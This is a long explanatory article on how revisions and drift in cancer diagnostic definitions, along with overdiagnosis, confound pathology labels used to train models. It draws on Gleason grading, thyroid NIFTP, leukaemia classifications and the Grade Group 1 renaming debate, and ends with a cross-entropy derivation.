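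The 2019 conference dealt mainly with small amounts of a pattern. On a biopsy, pathologists now count any amount of a higher-grade pattern as the second part of the score. In a surgically removed prostate, the pattern counts this way only if it makes up at least 5% of the tumour. Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders describe a tumour with 60% pattern 3, 38% pattern 4 and 2% pattern 5. On a biopsy, it scores 3 + 5 = 8, which is Grade Group 4. In a removed prostate, a tumour with the same proportions scores 3 + 4 = 7, which is Grade Group 2, with a note about the pattern 5.

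Faraj and colleagues tested whether the 2005 rules predict outcomes better than the old ones. Specialists regraded 333 prostates removed between 1992 and 2010, without knowing what had happened to the patients. The score changed for 57 men, including 37 of the 123 whose cancer later spread. Within five years of surgery, the cancer had spread in 8.4% of men whose score stayed the same, 24.5% of those whose score rose by one point and 44.4% of those whose score rose by two.

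This is good evidence that regrading moved the right tumours. It is weaker evidence for the new rules, because general pathologists had originally graded some of the cases, and specialists might have corrected those grades under the old rules too. The group also included no men whose original score was 6. *Intermediate risk prostate tumors contain lethal subtypes* (Harryman, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) summarises figures that cover such men, from the Rotterdam part of a European screening trial. Of 79 men with an old score of 6 or less, 15 had died of prostate cancer. The newer rules raised the score to 7 for eight of those 15 and for 16 of the other 64. The revision therefore moved a larger share of the fatal cancers, but two-thirds of the men it moved had not died of the disease.

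Outdated labels can also make a new test look better than it is. For 260 of the men in the American study, Faraj and colleagues had results from Decipher, a genetic test that estimates the risk of spread. Each 0.1 rise in the Decipher result went with a 42% higher rate of spread when they adjusted for the original Gleason scores, but a 28% higher rate when they adjusted for the regraded scores. An up-to-date reading of the slide already contained part of the information the test seemed to add.

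### Better survival without fewer deaths

Albertsen, Hanley and colleagues measured how far prostate cancer grades had shifted in *Prostate cancer and the Will Rogers phenomenon* (2005). They used the Connecticut Tumor Registry to find 1,858 men aged 75 or under who were diagnosed with prostate cancer between 1990 and 1992. Between 2002 and 2004, an experienced pathologist reread the slides without seeing the original scores. The average score rose from 5.95 to 6.8, according to a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, *Improved survival rate after prostate cancer treatment may reflect a statistical artifact*.

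The researchers then calculated death rates as if they were comparing two generations of patients, adjusting for differences in Gleason score. With the original scores, the rate was 2.08 prostate cancer deaths per 100 years of follow-up. With the new scores it was 1.50, or 28% lower, even though the men and the number of deaths were the same.

The effect takes its name from a joke attributed to the comedian Will Rogers, that migrants who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. Suppose 100 patients have low-grade cancer. Eighty of them have a 5% risk of dying, and the other 20, whose tumours look slightly worse, have a 20% risk. Another 100 patients have high-grade cancer and a 40% risk. A revision then moves those 20 patients into the high-grade group.

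| Group | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|
| Low grade | 8 of 100 (8%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| High grade | 40 of 100 (40%) | 44 of 120 (36.7%) |
| Everyone | 48 of 200 (24%) | 48 of 200 (24%) |

Mortality falls in both groups, although no patient lives longer. This happens whenever the patients who move have a higher risk than the average of the group they leave and a lower risk than the average of the group they join. Patients nearest the boundary usually meet both conditions, so almost any sensible change to the threshold between two grades will have this effect.

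The same arithmetic affects anyone who attaches a risk to a label. Patients labelled "low grade" have an 8% chance of death in a dataset from before this imaginary revision and a 5% chance in one from after it. Pooling the two datasets gives a figure in between, which is wrong for both.

### When the standard moves without a revision

The Connecticut rereading ended in 2004, a year before the first major revision of Gleason's rules, so that revision cannot explain why the scores rose. Either pathologists had gradually begun to give higher grades, which would be diagnostic drift, or the one pathologist who reread the slides was stricter than the many who first read them.

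*Low‐risk prostate lesions* (Semsarian, Ma and colleagues, 2023) brings together four studies in which pathologists regraded old prostate slides without seeing the original scores.

| Study | Original diagnosis | Rereading | Cases | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chism | 1987–1993 | 1998 | 23 biopsies with score 6 | 17 (74%) | 2 (9%) |
| Smith | 1989–1991 | 2000 | 38 biopsies and removed prostates | 10 (26%) | 2 (5%) |
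| Albertsen | 1990–1992 | 2002–2004 | 454 biopsies with score 6 | 171 (38%) | 22 (5%) |
| Swanson | 1985–1995 | Not stated (published 2020) | 499 removed prostates | 329 (66%) | 15 (3%) |

Smith's study is the smallest, but it best separates the two explanations because the same two pathologists read the slides both times. Ten of their scores went up and two went down. Random inconsistency would have produced a more even split, so their scoring standard had probably shifted upward over about ten years. However, only 12 scores changed, and the two pathologists might not have been typical.

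Semsarian and colleagues attribute the upgrading partly to published changes and partly to pathologists' unspoken thresholds. Three of the four rereadings took place before 2005, so the unspoken thresholds must explain most of the upgrading in those three. The large shift in Swanson's study may include the effects of the revisions, but the study can't show how large those effects were because it used a different kind of specimen and a different reader. Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders write that the 2005 conference responded to new evidence and to changes in clinical practice, so the revision partly formalized what many pathologists were already doing. A team that assumes all labels from before 2005 share one definition will miss much of the change.

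Pathologists at Massachusetts General Hospital re-examined skin lesions from 20 years earlier without knowing the original diagnoses. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* (Elder, 2024) reports that they classified as melanoma about a third of the lesions originally diagnosed as atypical or dysplastic nevi. These nevi look abnormal under the microscope, so the result does not apply to ordinary moles.

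That figure counts only the nevi that were relabeled as melanomas. The American skin study showed that pathologists often change their own answers on a second reading, so some of these nevi would probably have been relabeled even without any drift. Measuring the drift also requires knowing how many of the old melanomas were relabeled as nevi.

Other evidence suggests that pathologists did become more willing to diagnose melanoma. In 1953, the pathologists Allen and Spitz published a picture whose caption identifies an "activated junctional nevus" about to become cancer. Kittler (2021), in *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma*, says the picture shows melanoma in situ, the non-invasive form. Before the 1980s, most doctors regarded that stage as a precursor of melanoma. Then the pathologist A. Bernard Ackerman campaigned for calling it melanoma, and public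 campaigns led more people to have their moles checked. Skin doctors also began using a handheld magnifier, the dermatoscope, which helped them find smaller and smaller lesions. Pathologists lowered their thresholds for diagnosing melanoma during the same period.

Some of this may be revision rather than drift. In 1992, a panel at a US National Institutes of Health conference agreed that melanoma in situ is a distinct entity, which Kittler treats as its official acceptance as real melanoma. If the old diagnoses in the Massachusetts study were made before then, some of the lesions may have changed category because of that decision. Drift and revision are hard to tell apart when a committee approves a change already under way.

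### A cancer that lost its name

Thyroid pathologists made a change in the opposite direction, and its date is well known. One form of thyroid cancer, the encapsulated follicular variant of papillary carcinoma, sits inside a capsule of fibrous tissue. Its cells have the pale, irregular nuclei typical of papillary cancer, but they form small round follicles instead of finger-like papillae. In *Nomenclature Revision for Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma* (2016), Nikiforov, Seethala and colleagues asked whether these tumours were dangerous enough to count as cancer if they had not grown into or through the capsule.

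Twenty-four thyroid pathologists from seven countries reviewed slides from 13 hospitals and agreed on diagnostic criteria. They identified 109 patients with non-invasive tumours who had at least ten years of follow-up. Surgeons had removed only half of the thyroid in 67 of these patients, and none of the 109 had received radioactive iodine, a common treatment for thyroid cancer. After a median of 13 years, all 109 were alive with no sign of disease. In a comparison group of 101 patients whose tumours had invaded the capsule or blood vessels, 12 had a recurrence or other adverse event. The cancer spread to distant organs in five of them, and two died of it.

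The group renamed the non-invasive tumour "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features" (NIFTP), which removed the word "carcinoma". They estimated that the change would affect more than 45,000 patients a year worldwide.

The evidence is strong by the standards of tumour classification, but it has limits. If the true rate of recurrence were 2.7%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 109 patients. Requiring ten years of follow-up could also have excluded patients who did badly early on. And every patient had surgery, so the results show only that the tumour is harmless after it is removed.

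Old cases labelled "follicular variant of papillary carcinoma" cannot all be relabelled NIFTP, because the old label covered both invasive and non-invasive tumours and splits into at least two new ones. To relabel a case as NIFTP, someone must confirm that no part of the tumour has broken through the capsule. If the original pathologist sampled only part of the capsule, the archived slides are not enough to confirm this, and a laboratory would have to cut more from whatever tissue remains. Nikiforov and colleagues at first allowed papillae in up to 1% of a NIFTP tumour but ruled them out altogether in 2018, so a NIFTP label also needs a date.

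### Two definitions at the same time

Even a label's exact date may not show which definition it was made under. Two competing classifications of blood cancers came out in 2022: the fifth edition of the WHO classification and the International Consensus Classification (ICC). Their differences include where they draw the border between acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) and the myelodysplastic syndromes (MDS), in which the bone marrow produces defective blood cells. Pathologists distinguish the two partly by the percentage of blasts (immature cells), and had long used 20% as the threshold for AML in most cases.

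*Cancer Classification Clarification* (Lee, 2023) explains how the WHO and ICC definitions of AML differ. For leukaemias with certain defining genetic abnormalities, the WHO mostly dropped the blast cut-off, while the ICC set it at 10%. The ICC also created a category called MDS/AML for patients who have 10–19% blasts and none of those abnormalities. A patient with 7% blasts and a mutation in the gene *NPM1* therefore has AML according to the WHO but not according to the ICC. A patient with 15% blasts and no defining abnormality has MDS under the WHO's rules and MDS/AML under the ICC's.

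At a conference in December 2022, Huber and colleagues presented a study of 1,451 cases of AML and MDS whose title asked whether the field was inventing "a Babylonian confusion of languages". They found that the two systems are largely similar and that the differences affect only a small number of patients, who are at the boundary between two diagnoses. They still expected the differences to confuse doctors and patients, and they concluded that both systems require thorough genetic testing. Researchers can work out either diagnosis from a dataset that keeps the blast percentage and the genetic results, but not from one that records only the word "AML".

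A similar conflict began in prostate grading in 2019, over intraductal carcinoma, in which cancer cells fill the prostate's existing ducts. When ordinary invasive cancer was also present, ISUP told pathologists to include the intraductal part in the Gleason score, while the Genitourinary Pathology Society (GUPS) told them to leave it out and describe it in a comment. A biopsy whose cancer is 90% pattern 3 and 10% intraductal would therefore score 3 + 4 = 7, or Grade Group 2, under ISUP's rules, but Grade Group 1 with a comment under GUPS's. Both societies recommended treatment for such patients, so the difference may have affected datasets more than care.

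The Genitourinary Pathology Society and the International Society of Urological Pathology published a joint recommendation in December 2025 (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Thirty pathologists voted in three rounds, with two-thirds agreement counting as consensus. Twenty-one voted to include intraductal carcinoma when the invasive part is only Grade Group 1, one more than consensus required. Shah and colleagues say that such recommendations rest on "subjective expert interpretation of inconclusive data", partly because surgeons remove the prostate in fewer than a third of localised cases, so nobody can check what most biopsies missed.

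### An edition that arrives in stages

The WHO's sixth edition is now causing similar difficulties. The International Collaboration on Cancer Reporting (ICCR), which publishes templates for pathology reports, announced in *New WHO Classification for Digestive System Tumours online* (2026) that a test version of the first volume had gone online in January 2026, six months before the printed book. A test version of the breast volume followed in April, according to the ICCR's *New WHO Classification for Breast Tumours online* (2026). Until the volumes on other organs are out, "the current WHO classification" will mean the sixth edition for some tumours and the fifth for others.

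In March 2026, two pathologists could each have followed an available WHO classification and reached different diagnoses for the colon polyp whose abnormal cells have just entered the lamina propria. One using the online version could have diagnosed intramucosal adenocarcinoma, while one using the printed fifth edition could have diagnosed high-grade dysplasia.

Hospitals also adopt revised definitions at different times. *The importance of histopathologic review of biopsies in patients with prostate cancer*, a study of 402 patients at a Brazilian university hospital, reports that the hospital's pathology department adopted the 2005 Gleason rules as soon as they appeared. Many of the patients arrived with results from smaller clinics, which may have adopted the rules later.

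Cancer registries store diagnoses as codes from the International Classification of Diseases for Oncology (ICD-O), which has its own editions. NAACCR (2025), the association of North American cancer registries, issued guidelines for cases diagnosed from 1 January 2026 that use an updated ICD-O-3.2, with changes drawn from the WHO's fifth edition. The National Cancer Registry Ireland (NCRI) has already moved to ICD-O-4. IARC's *ICD-O-4* explains that the new codes have five digits for the type of tumour, which makes room for many more specific diagnoses. IARC also lists the differences from ICD-O-3.2, so researchers can trace what happened to each code, provided they know which version the registry used.

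The edition number can also be ambiguous, because IARC published revised versions of two fourth-edition volumes, on brain tumours in 2016 and on blood cancers in 2017. "WHO fourth edition" can therefore refer to two different definitions of the same brain tumour, so a label also needs the year.

### Working out the definition for old labels

*Cribriform versus Intraductal*, a review of prostate pathology, urges pathologists to state in every report which version of the Gleason rules they used. When a report does not name one, its vocabulary can narrow the possibilities. "Grade Group 2" almost certainly means that the pathologist wrote the report after the 2014 conference, and "NIFTP" points to 2016 or later. A Gleason score of 4 on a needle biopsy suggests a diagnosis from before 2005. Staff in the pathology department may also remember when they switched definitions, or have kept the memo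 about the change.

Counting diagnoses over time can also help. If a hospital's share of Gleason 7 cancers jumps within a few months of a revision, the pathologists probably adopted it then. A slow rise over ten years is harder to interpret. The grading may have drifted, or the patients may have changed, as they did when PSA testing spread in the late 1980s and 1990s and doctors began to find many more low-risk cancers.

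Rereading a sample of slides can distinguish these explanations. The team mixes old and recent slides, hides their dates and has the same pathologists read them all under one edition. If the readers raise the grades of old slides much more often than recent ones, the grading standard has changed. If they raise both equally often, the readers are stricter than the hospital's own pathologists. If they mostly confirm the original grades in both groups, the rise came from a change in the patients.

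The readers should see the same type of specimen as the original pathologist. *Race, tumor location, and disease progression among low‐risk prostate cancer patients* (Mygatt, Cullen and colleagues, 2020) covers 539 men whose biopsies had scored 6 or less and who had surgery between 1996 and 2008. When one pathologist graded the removed prostates under the 2014 rules, 363 scored 7 or more. The new rules explain some of the higher scores, but a needle biopsy samples only a small part of the prostate and can miss the worst area.

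### What to record for each label

A dataset should contain enough information for someone to redo this work when the definition next changes. The entries below are for an imaginary prostate biopsy.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis in the pathologist's words | "Gleason 3 + 3 = 6, with a few small cribriform glands" |
| Date of the diagnosis | 14 March 2013 |
| Definition used, with its publisher and year | ISUP 2005 |
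| How the team knows | Inferred from the date on which the hospital switched |
| Code and version of the code | 8140/3, ICD-O-3 |
| Type of specimen | Needle biopsy |
| Measurements behind the diagnosis | 100% pattern 3 |
| Extra tests | Basal-cell stain not done |
| Who read it | Pathologist 7, generalist, hospital B |
| Later readings | June 2024, pathologist 12, ISUP 2019: 3 + 4 = 7, Grade Group 2 |

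Recorded measurements often let researchers apply a new threshold without going back to the slide. If the entry gives 4% blasts or 30% pattern 4, a computer can sort the case again. For tests, "not done" and "negative" have to be separate entries, because a leukaemia with no recorded mutation may have none, or the hospital may never have tested for one.

New readings should go beside the old ones and never replace them. *Long‐term outcomes of cribriform‐positive and cribriform‐negative prostate cancer treated with radical prostatectomy*, which uses tissue from the British ProtecT trial, is a good example. It reports that the original pathologists followed the 2005 rules and that two specialists, with a third to settle disagreements, regraded the tissue under the 2019 rules. It also reports that the specialists had to judge intraductal carcinoma by appearance because a stain that helps identify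 it was not routinely available. With both sets of grades, researchers can count how many patients changed category and check what happened to them.

If nobody can establish which definition a pathologist used, the field should contain "unknown". A guess based on the date looks the same as a fact once it is in the table, and it is most likely to be wrong in the years just after a revision, when only some hospitals have switched.

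## Separating disease that meets the definition from disease that does harm

A team may know who made a diagnosis, when, and under which edition, and still not know whether the tumour was dangerous. Researchers have good evidence that many diagnosed cancers are harmless, but almost all of it comes from counting diagnoses and deaths in large groups of people. These counts give a rough estimate of how many tumours were harmless but don't show which patients had them.

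### Why the overdiagnosed patient is so hard to find

Suppose a surgeon removes a 6 mm thyroid cancer from a woman of 60, and she dies of a stroke at 85. Her medical record would look the same whether the operation saved her life or removed a tumour that would have caused no trouble in those 25 years.

Doctors can occasionally recognise overdiagnosis afterwards, when a patient with an untreated tumour dies of something else without ever having had symptoms from it. Pathologists also find harmless cancers at autopsy. Srivastava and colleagues report that among American men who died of other causes in their seventies, 36% of white men and 51% of black men had prostate cancer. Semsarian and colleagues summarise a review of 29 autopsy studies, which estimated that 5% of men under 30 and 59% of men over 79 have prostate cancer. But nobody diagnosed these cancers while the men were alive, so they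 are missing from the biopsy archives that research teams use.

No slide in a training set therefore carries the label "overdiagnosed", and harmless and lethal cancers are all labelled "cancer". Estimates for whole populations can't supply the missing label, because they don't identify which cancers are harmless. If 75% of small thyroid cancers are harmless, a team could attach the number 0.75 to every slide of a small thyroid cancer, but the same number on every slide can't teach a model to distinguish the harmless cancers from the rest.

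### Counting the excess

Screening is better at finding slow-growing tumours than fast-growing ones. A tumour that takes ten years to cause symptoms will be present at several check-ups, while one that takes six months can appear and make the patient ill between two of them. Screening therefore finds a disproportionate number of the tumours least likely to do harm.

A randomised trial gives the most direct count of the excess. Researchers invite one group to screening but not the other. At first the screened group has more diagnoses, partly because screening finds some cancers years early. If all the cancers found by screening would eventually have caused symptoms, the other group's total should catch up after screening stops. Any excess that remains many years later consists of cancers that would have gone undiagnosed without screening.

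*Comparison of the Swedish and Finnish Centers in the European Randomized Study* reports results from two centers in a trial of PSA screening after a median follow-up of 16 years. In Göteborg, doctors had diagnosed prostate cancer in 135 of every 1,000 men invited to screening, compared with 97 of every 1,000 men who were not invited. In Finland the figures were 105 and 89. Some of the extra diagnoses may still be due to early detection, since the slowest cancers can take more than 16 years to cause symptoms.

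Screening can save lives and cause overdiagnosis at the same time. In Göteborg, 8 men per 1,000 in the group invited to screening had died of prostate cancer, compared with 12.5 per 1,000 in the group not invited. In Finland, about 7 per 1,000 had died in both groups. *The Benefits and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer in Adults* pools three large trials and estimates that screening prevents about one death for every 1,000 men invited. Bowel screening has similarly mixed effects. Srivastava and colleagues report that it reduced bowel cancer deaths by 31% in a British trial and 26% in an American one, but that only about 5% of the adenomas doctors remove would have become cancer.

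Most estimates of overdiagnosis rely on national statistics instead. In the late 1970s, American doctors diagnosed DCIS in 10 of every 100,000 women a year. By 2008–2012, after mammography had spread, the figure was 79. If half of the extra cases would have become invasive, finding and treating them should have prevented about 35 invasive cancers per 100,000 women a year. But the rate of invasive cancer rose from 217 to 281. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that mammography finds many cases of DCIS that would never progress. The figures alone do not prove this, because invasive cancer could have become more common for other reasons and hidden the benefit.

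The same problem affects any argument based on a flat death rate. If dangerous cancers became more common while earlier or better treatment cured more of them, deaths could stay level even without overdiagnosis. Researchers have to look for other evidence, such as a fall in advanced cancers, which should follow if screening is catching dangerous tumours early.

Srivastava and colleagues collected estimates that range widely, even for the same cancer:

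| Cancer | Evidence | Share of cases that were overdiagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 18 population and cohort studies | 5–50% |
| Breast | Three randomised trials | 11–22% |
| Prostate | European screening trial | 50% |
| Prostate | American screening trial | 21% |
| Lung | Danish screening trial | 67% |
| Lung | Italian screening trial | None found |

Part of the variation comes from the choice of denominator. Twenty excess cancers in a trial could be 40% of the 50 cancers that screening found, but only 20% of the 100 cancers diagnosed in the screened group over the whole trial. Both percentages are correct, and newspapers could report either as "the overdiagnosis rate". The excess also looks larger if follow-up ends too soon, and smaller if people in the comparison group arrange their own tests. Chance probably contributed as well, because the two lung trials each screened only about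 2,000 people or fewer.

Experts also disagree about which method to trust. One systematic review preferred well-run population and cohort studies, while the US Preventive Services Task Force considered the three breast cancer trials the least biased.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea's national cancer screening programme, launched in 1999, did not cover the thyroid, but cheap ultrasound scans of the neck became common. In *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) say that these scans led to a surge in diagnoses. By 2012 the rate of diagnosis was 12 times the 1999 rate, according to *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*. A review of 5,796 patients' records, described in MDedge's *Summaries of Must-Read Clinical Literature,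 Guidelines, and FDA Actions*, found that tumours smaller than 20 mm made up 94.4% of the increase between 1999 and 2008.

Lumley (2014), in *What overdiagnosis looks like*, points out that deaths from thyroid cancer did not change. According to figures Lumley quotes, surgery left 11% of more than 15,000 Korean patients with hypoparathyroidism, a hormone deficiency that disturbs the body's calcium levels, and 2% with a paralysed vocal cord.

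In 2010 the Korean Thyroid Association restricted needle biopsies, and in 2014 a group of doctors publicly warned against thyroid screening. The rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis fell from 91.9 per 100,000 people in 2012 to 50.6 in 2015. This fall is the strongest evidence that most of the earlier rise was overdiagnosis. If pollution or obesity had caused most of the rise, the rate probably would not have fallen so far in three years.

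HospiMedica's *Root Cause of Thyroid Cancer Epidemic Due to Overdiagnosis* reports a 2016 estimate that about 90% of thyroid cancers in South Korean women, and 70% in men, were overdiagnosed. *Evolving epidemiological patterns of thyroid cancer and estimates of overdiagnosis* puts the share for women above 85% in 2013–17. Across 63 countries, it attributes 1.7 million of 2.3 million cases to overdiagnosis.

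Estimates of this type often rely on how diagnoses vary with age. Deaths from thyroid cancer become more common with age, but in most countries diagnoses now rise and then fall. Researchers can compare today's diagnoses with the pattern in Nordic countries before 1975, when doctors found few small tumours, and treat the surplus among younger people as overdiagnosis. Francis, Davies and colleagues (2026) object in *Overdiagnosis of Papillary Thyroid Cancer* that this method uses people over 65 as its baseline and so assumes that none of them are overdiagnosed.

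They simulated the American population instead. Their model gives each patient with papillary thyroid cancer one date of death from the cancer and another from some other cause, and counts the case as an overdiagnosis if the other cause comes first. Since nobody knows how untreated tumours would behave, they ran two extreme versions. In the first, every tumour immediately becomes as deadly as one that has spread to distant organs, and the overdiagnosis rate is 72%. In the second, tumours grow at their estimated natural rate and are treated only if they spread to distant organs, and the rate is 94%.

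These figures are high partly because the model counts only deaths. Under the usual definition, which also includes symptoms, a tumour that would have grown until the patient had trouble swallowing is not an overdiagnosis, but the model classifies it as one if it would not have killed her.

A real increase in risk may explain a small part of the rise in thyroid cancer diagnoses. Kim and colleagues cite American research in which deaths from the disease kept rising after diagnoses began to fall, which suggests that some of the earlier increase was real. But when Francis and colleagues assumed that the underlying risk had grown by 3% a year since 1975, that growth still accounted for a negligible share of the rise in diagnoses.

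Kim and colleagues also raise the possibility that South Korean doctors have started to miss dangerous tumours. They followed 434,228 patients and calculated their death rate from thyroid cancer by year of diagnosis. The rate was 1.94 deaths per 1,000 years of follow-up for patients diagnosed in 2005, 0.76 for those diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018.

Much of this rise would have happened anyway. The calculation divides deaths by the follow-up time of diagnosed patients, so the rate rises when doctors stop diagnosing harmless tumours. Diagnoses fell by nearly half, which could almost double the death rate without any extra deaths. Follow-up also ended in 2019, so for patients diagnosed in 2018 it covers only the first year or two, when people with very advanced cancer tend to die. Earlier studies divided deaths by the whole population, which avoids the first problem,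 and found that mortality kept falling. Kim and colleagues had no data on tumour type or stage, so they could not check whether more tumours were aggressive.

### Melanoma in situ

The evidence on melanoma in situ is similar but less clear. Greco and colleagues report that diagnoses in Denmark rose by 476% in men and 357% in women between 1999 and 2019. Biopsies also increased, while deaths from melanoma stayed about level. Better treatment of advanced melanoma might have kept deaths down while dangerous tumours became more common. But a large American screening initiative found more thin melanomas and no fewer thick ones, which is hard to explain if the thin ones were dangerous tumours caught early.

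Greco and colleagues cite data from Queensland, Scotland and the United States in which people diagnosed with melanoma in situ were the same age as or older than people diagnosed with invasive melanoma. If melanoma in situ were always an early stage of the invasive form, the people diagnosed with it should on average be younger.

Published estimates of overdiagnosis range from 29% to 60% for melanoma as a whole and are higher for melanoma in situ. An Australian study estimated that 71–76% of in situ cases diagnosed in 2021, or about 20,000 people, were overdiagnosed. An American analysis of population trends gave more than 80% for some groups. For such figures, researchers have to estimate how many melanomas doctors would have diagnosed if their habits had not changed. If researchers assume that the true risk stayed constant, they will attribute the whole increase in diagnoses to overdiagnosis,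 although more sun exposure could account for some of it.

The rise in national melanoma totals also combines two changes that affect training data differently. Doctors now biopsy more lesions, which adds more harmless melanomas to an archive. Pathologists' threshold for melanoma has also drifted, so old and new labels contradict each other. In one survey, nearly half of skin pathologists, the specialists who write these labels, considered melanoma in situ overdiagnosed.

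### Whether Grade Group 1 is cancer

Prostate specialists are debating whether to redefine prostate cancer so that the category matches harm more closely. Many want to stop calling Grade Group 1 disease "cancer", as thyroid pathologists did with the tumors they renamed NIFTP. About 100,000 American men a year are diagnosed with Grade Group 1 disease. Guidelines recommend active surveillance for nearly all of them, which means regular tests, with treatment only if the disease gets worse.

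Grade Group 1 prostate cancer seems close to harmless. Of 1,818 men under surveillance at Johns Hopkins, some for more than ten years, four died of prostate cancer and one developed metastases (Semsarian and colleagues). *When is prostate cancer really cancer?* (Cooperberg, Braun and colleagues, 2024) summarises an international symposium on the disease's name, where participants heard that Grade Group 1 is so common at autopsy that it may be a normal part of ageing. The fifty experts who took part reached no final conclusion, NEJM Clinician reported in 2025.

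The WHO kept the word "cancer" for grade group 1 prostate tumours in its 2022 classification. Netto, Amin and colleagues (2023) defend that decision in *Prostate adenocarcinoma grade group 1*. They argue that putting these tumours in the lowest of five groups already emphasises that the risk is generally low in the right clinical context, for example when the PSA level is below 10 and the tumour is small.

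In CAP Today's *Experts debate the pros and cons of a ‘noncancer’ nomenclature change* (2025), Rajal Shah, the president of the Genitourinary Pathology Society, makes the biological case for continuing to call Grade Group 1 prostate disease cancer. Like higher-grade cancer, Grade Group 1 glands have lost their basal cells, invade the surrounding tissue and often grow around nerves. Their cells also look the same, and they share many of the same genetic changes, though loss of the gene *PTEN* is much less common in Grade Group 1.

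Yet Shah would accept a non-cancer name for Grade Group 1 if a surgeon had removed the whole prostate and a pathologist had examined all of it. In a study of more than 14,000 men whose disease was graded this way, none died of it or had it spread to their lymph nodes. Shah treats a biopsy differently because the needle can miss worse disease nearby, not because of the cells or genes, which are the same in both.

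A registry study published in 2025 covered about 117,000 American men whose biopsies showed Grade Group 1 prostate cancer. When the researchers added information such as PSA levels and tumour size, about one in six men were at higher risk, according to NewYork-Presbyterian's *Not All Low-Grade Prostate Cancers Are Low Risk* (2025). HealthDay (2025) reports that 9% had favourable intermediate risk, 3% had unfavourable intermediate risk and 4% had high risk. In the high-risk group, 60% had worse features in their tissue than the biopsy had suggested.

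The researchers call attempts to rename Grade Group 1 misguided. Their results are strong evidence that a biopsy grade is not a complete assessment of the patient, but weaker evidence about the danger of Grade Group 1 tissue itself, because much of the extra risk may come from higher-grade cancer that the biopsy did not sample. A model trained to recognise Grade Group 1 on biopsy slides could label every slide correctly and still fail to identify the patients at higher risk, since the slides show neither the PSA level nor the unsampled tissue.

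### What the name makes people do

Ming Zhou, who argued for the new name against Shah, agrees that Grade Group 1 is cancer but wants to call it a "prostatic neoplasm" because the word "cancer" frightens patients into surgery or radiotherapy they don't need. Up to 40% of American men with Grade Group 1 have such treatment, which can cause incontinence and sexual problems. Opponents worry that men who are told they don't have cancer will skip their check-ups. According to Universimed, some participants at the symposium also feared that insurers would refuse to pay for the check-ups. Pathologists can't tell from slides which of these predictions is right.

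In May 2026, Andrew Vickers and colleagues published a model in *JAMA Oncology* that tries to weigh these effects. UCLA Health's *Should lowest-risk prostate 'cancer' still be called cancer?* reports the model's estimate that renaming would cause about 452 extra deaths a year in the United States because some men would abandon surveillance. It would prevent about 2,835 because more men would agree to PSA screening once they were less afraid of unnecessary treatment. Baranwal (2026), in *Redefining Grade Group 1 Prostate Disease May Reduce Prostate Cancer Deaths*, reports that a pessimistic version, with twice as many men abandoning surveillance and only a small increase in screening, still gave nearly 500 fewer deaths a year.

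The benefit depends entirely on a new name leading more men to be screened, an effect nobody has observed. It also depends on how many lives screening saves, and estimates of that vary widely. If screening prevents about one death per 1,000 men invited, as the pooled trials suggest, preventing 2,835 deaths a year would require nearly three million additional men to start screening every year. With the larger effect seen in Göteborg, it would require about 630,000. Both figures are rough because the trials did not follow men for life. Matthew Cooperberg, one of the model's creators, called it "a thought experiment" in an interview with Wolinsky, in *'Threading the Clinical Needle' on Gleason 6/GG1*. Vickers and colleagues nevertheless place the burden of proof on their opponents, who they say should argue that renaming would have almost no effect on screening or that other harms outweigh the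 lives saved (JAMA Network's *Prostate cancer mortality after relabeling low-grade prostate cancer as precancerous*).

In *Impact of diagnostic labels and management benefit to harms information*, Bell, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) tested how the name of a condition affects the choice of treatment. They asked 1,340 Australian men to imagine receiving a low-risk diagnosis after a prostate biopsy, and 1,435 women to imagine that their partner had, and randomly varied the name of the condition. Half of the participants also saw charts of the risks and benefits of each option. The table shows how many preferred surgery or radiotherapy to monitoring.

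| Name used | Men, no charts | Men, charts | Women, no charts | Women, charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk prostate cancer | 16.5% | 12.5% | 27.4% | 17.1% |
| Low-risk prostate neoplasm | 12.6% | 7.3% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Low-risk prostate lesion | 14.3% | 15.3% | 15.8% | 18.5% |

Among the men, the differences between names were small enough to be due to chance. Among women who saw no charts, "lesion" reduced the preference for treatment by 11.6 percentage points compared with "cancer". Showing women the charts while keeping the word "cancer" reduced it by almost as much, 10.3 points. The participants only imagined a diagnosis. The experiment also did not test whether a different name would make them more likely to have a PSA test, which is the effect the *JAMA Oncology* model most depends on.

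Practice also differs between countries that all call the disease cancer. Semsarian and colleagues report that about 50% of eligible men in the United States choose surveillance, compared with more than 90% in England and Wales. The word "cancer" therefore can't be the only reason so many men in the United States are treated.

If Grade Group 1 were renamed, a lookup table could convert every old label in a dataset, but the new name might also change how pathologists grade borderline tumours. In a survey by the Genitourinary Pathology Society, 82% of 196 respondents opposed the change, and 74% were concerned that pathologists would start to give these tumours a higher grade. A pathologist who hesitates between Grade Groups 1 and 2 can now choose the lower grade and still tell the patient that he has cancer. Under the new name, choosing the lower grade would mean telling him that he doesn't,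 and the pathologist could be sued if the tumour later spread. Pathologists might then put some tumours in Grade Group 2 that they would previously have put in Grade Group 1, even though the definition of Grade Group 2 hadn't changed.

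## Working out which category a model trained on mixed labels has learned

Suppose a hospital's pathologists switched to a new edition of the diagnostic classification partway through the years an archive covers, and a team trains one model on all the slides. Clear cancers and plainly harmless tissue have the same labels throughout, but the labels for boundary cases change with the edition, so the training set contains nearly identical images with opposite labels. For those images, standard training pushes the model's predicted probability of cancer toward the fraction of them labeled cancer, which anyone can calculate in advance.

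### What training aims at

Take all the images that look like one particular boundary lesion, and let *q* be the share of them labelled "cancer". The model gives each of them the same score *p* for cancer. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is −log *p* when the label is "cancer" and −log(1 − *p*) when it isn't, so the average penalty is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

The slope of this curve is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* = *q*. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the score therefore settles at the share of similar images that carried the label.

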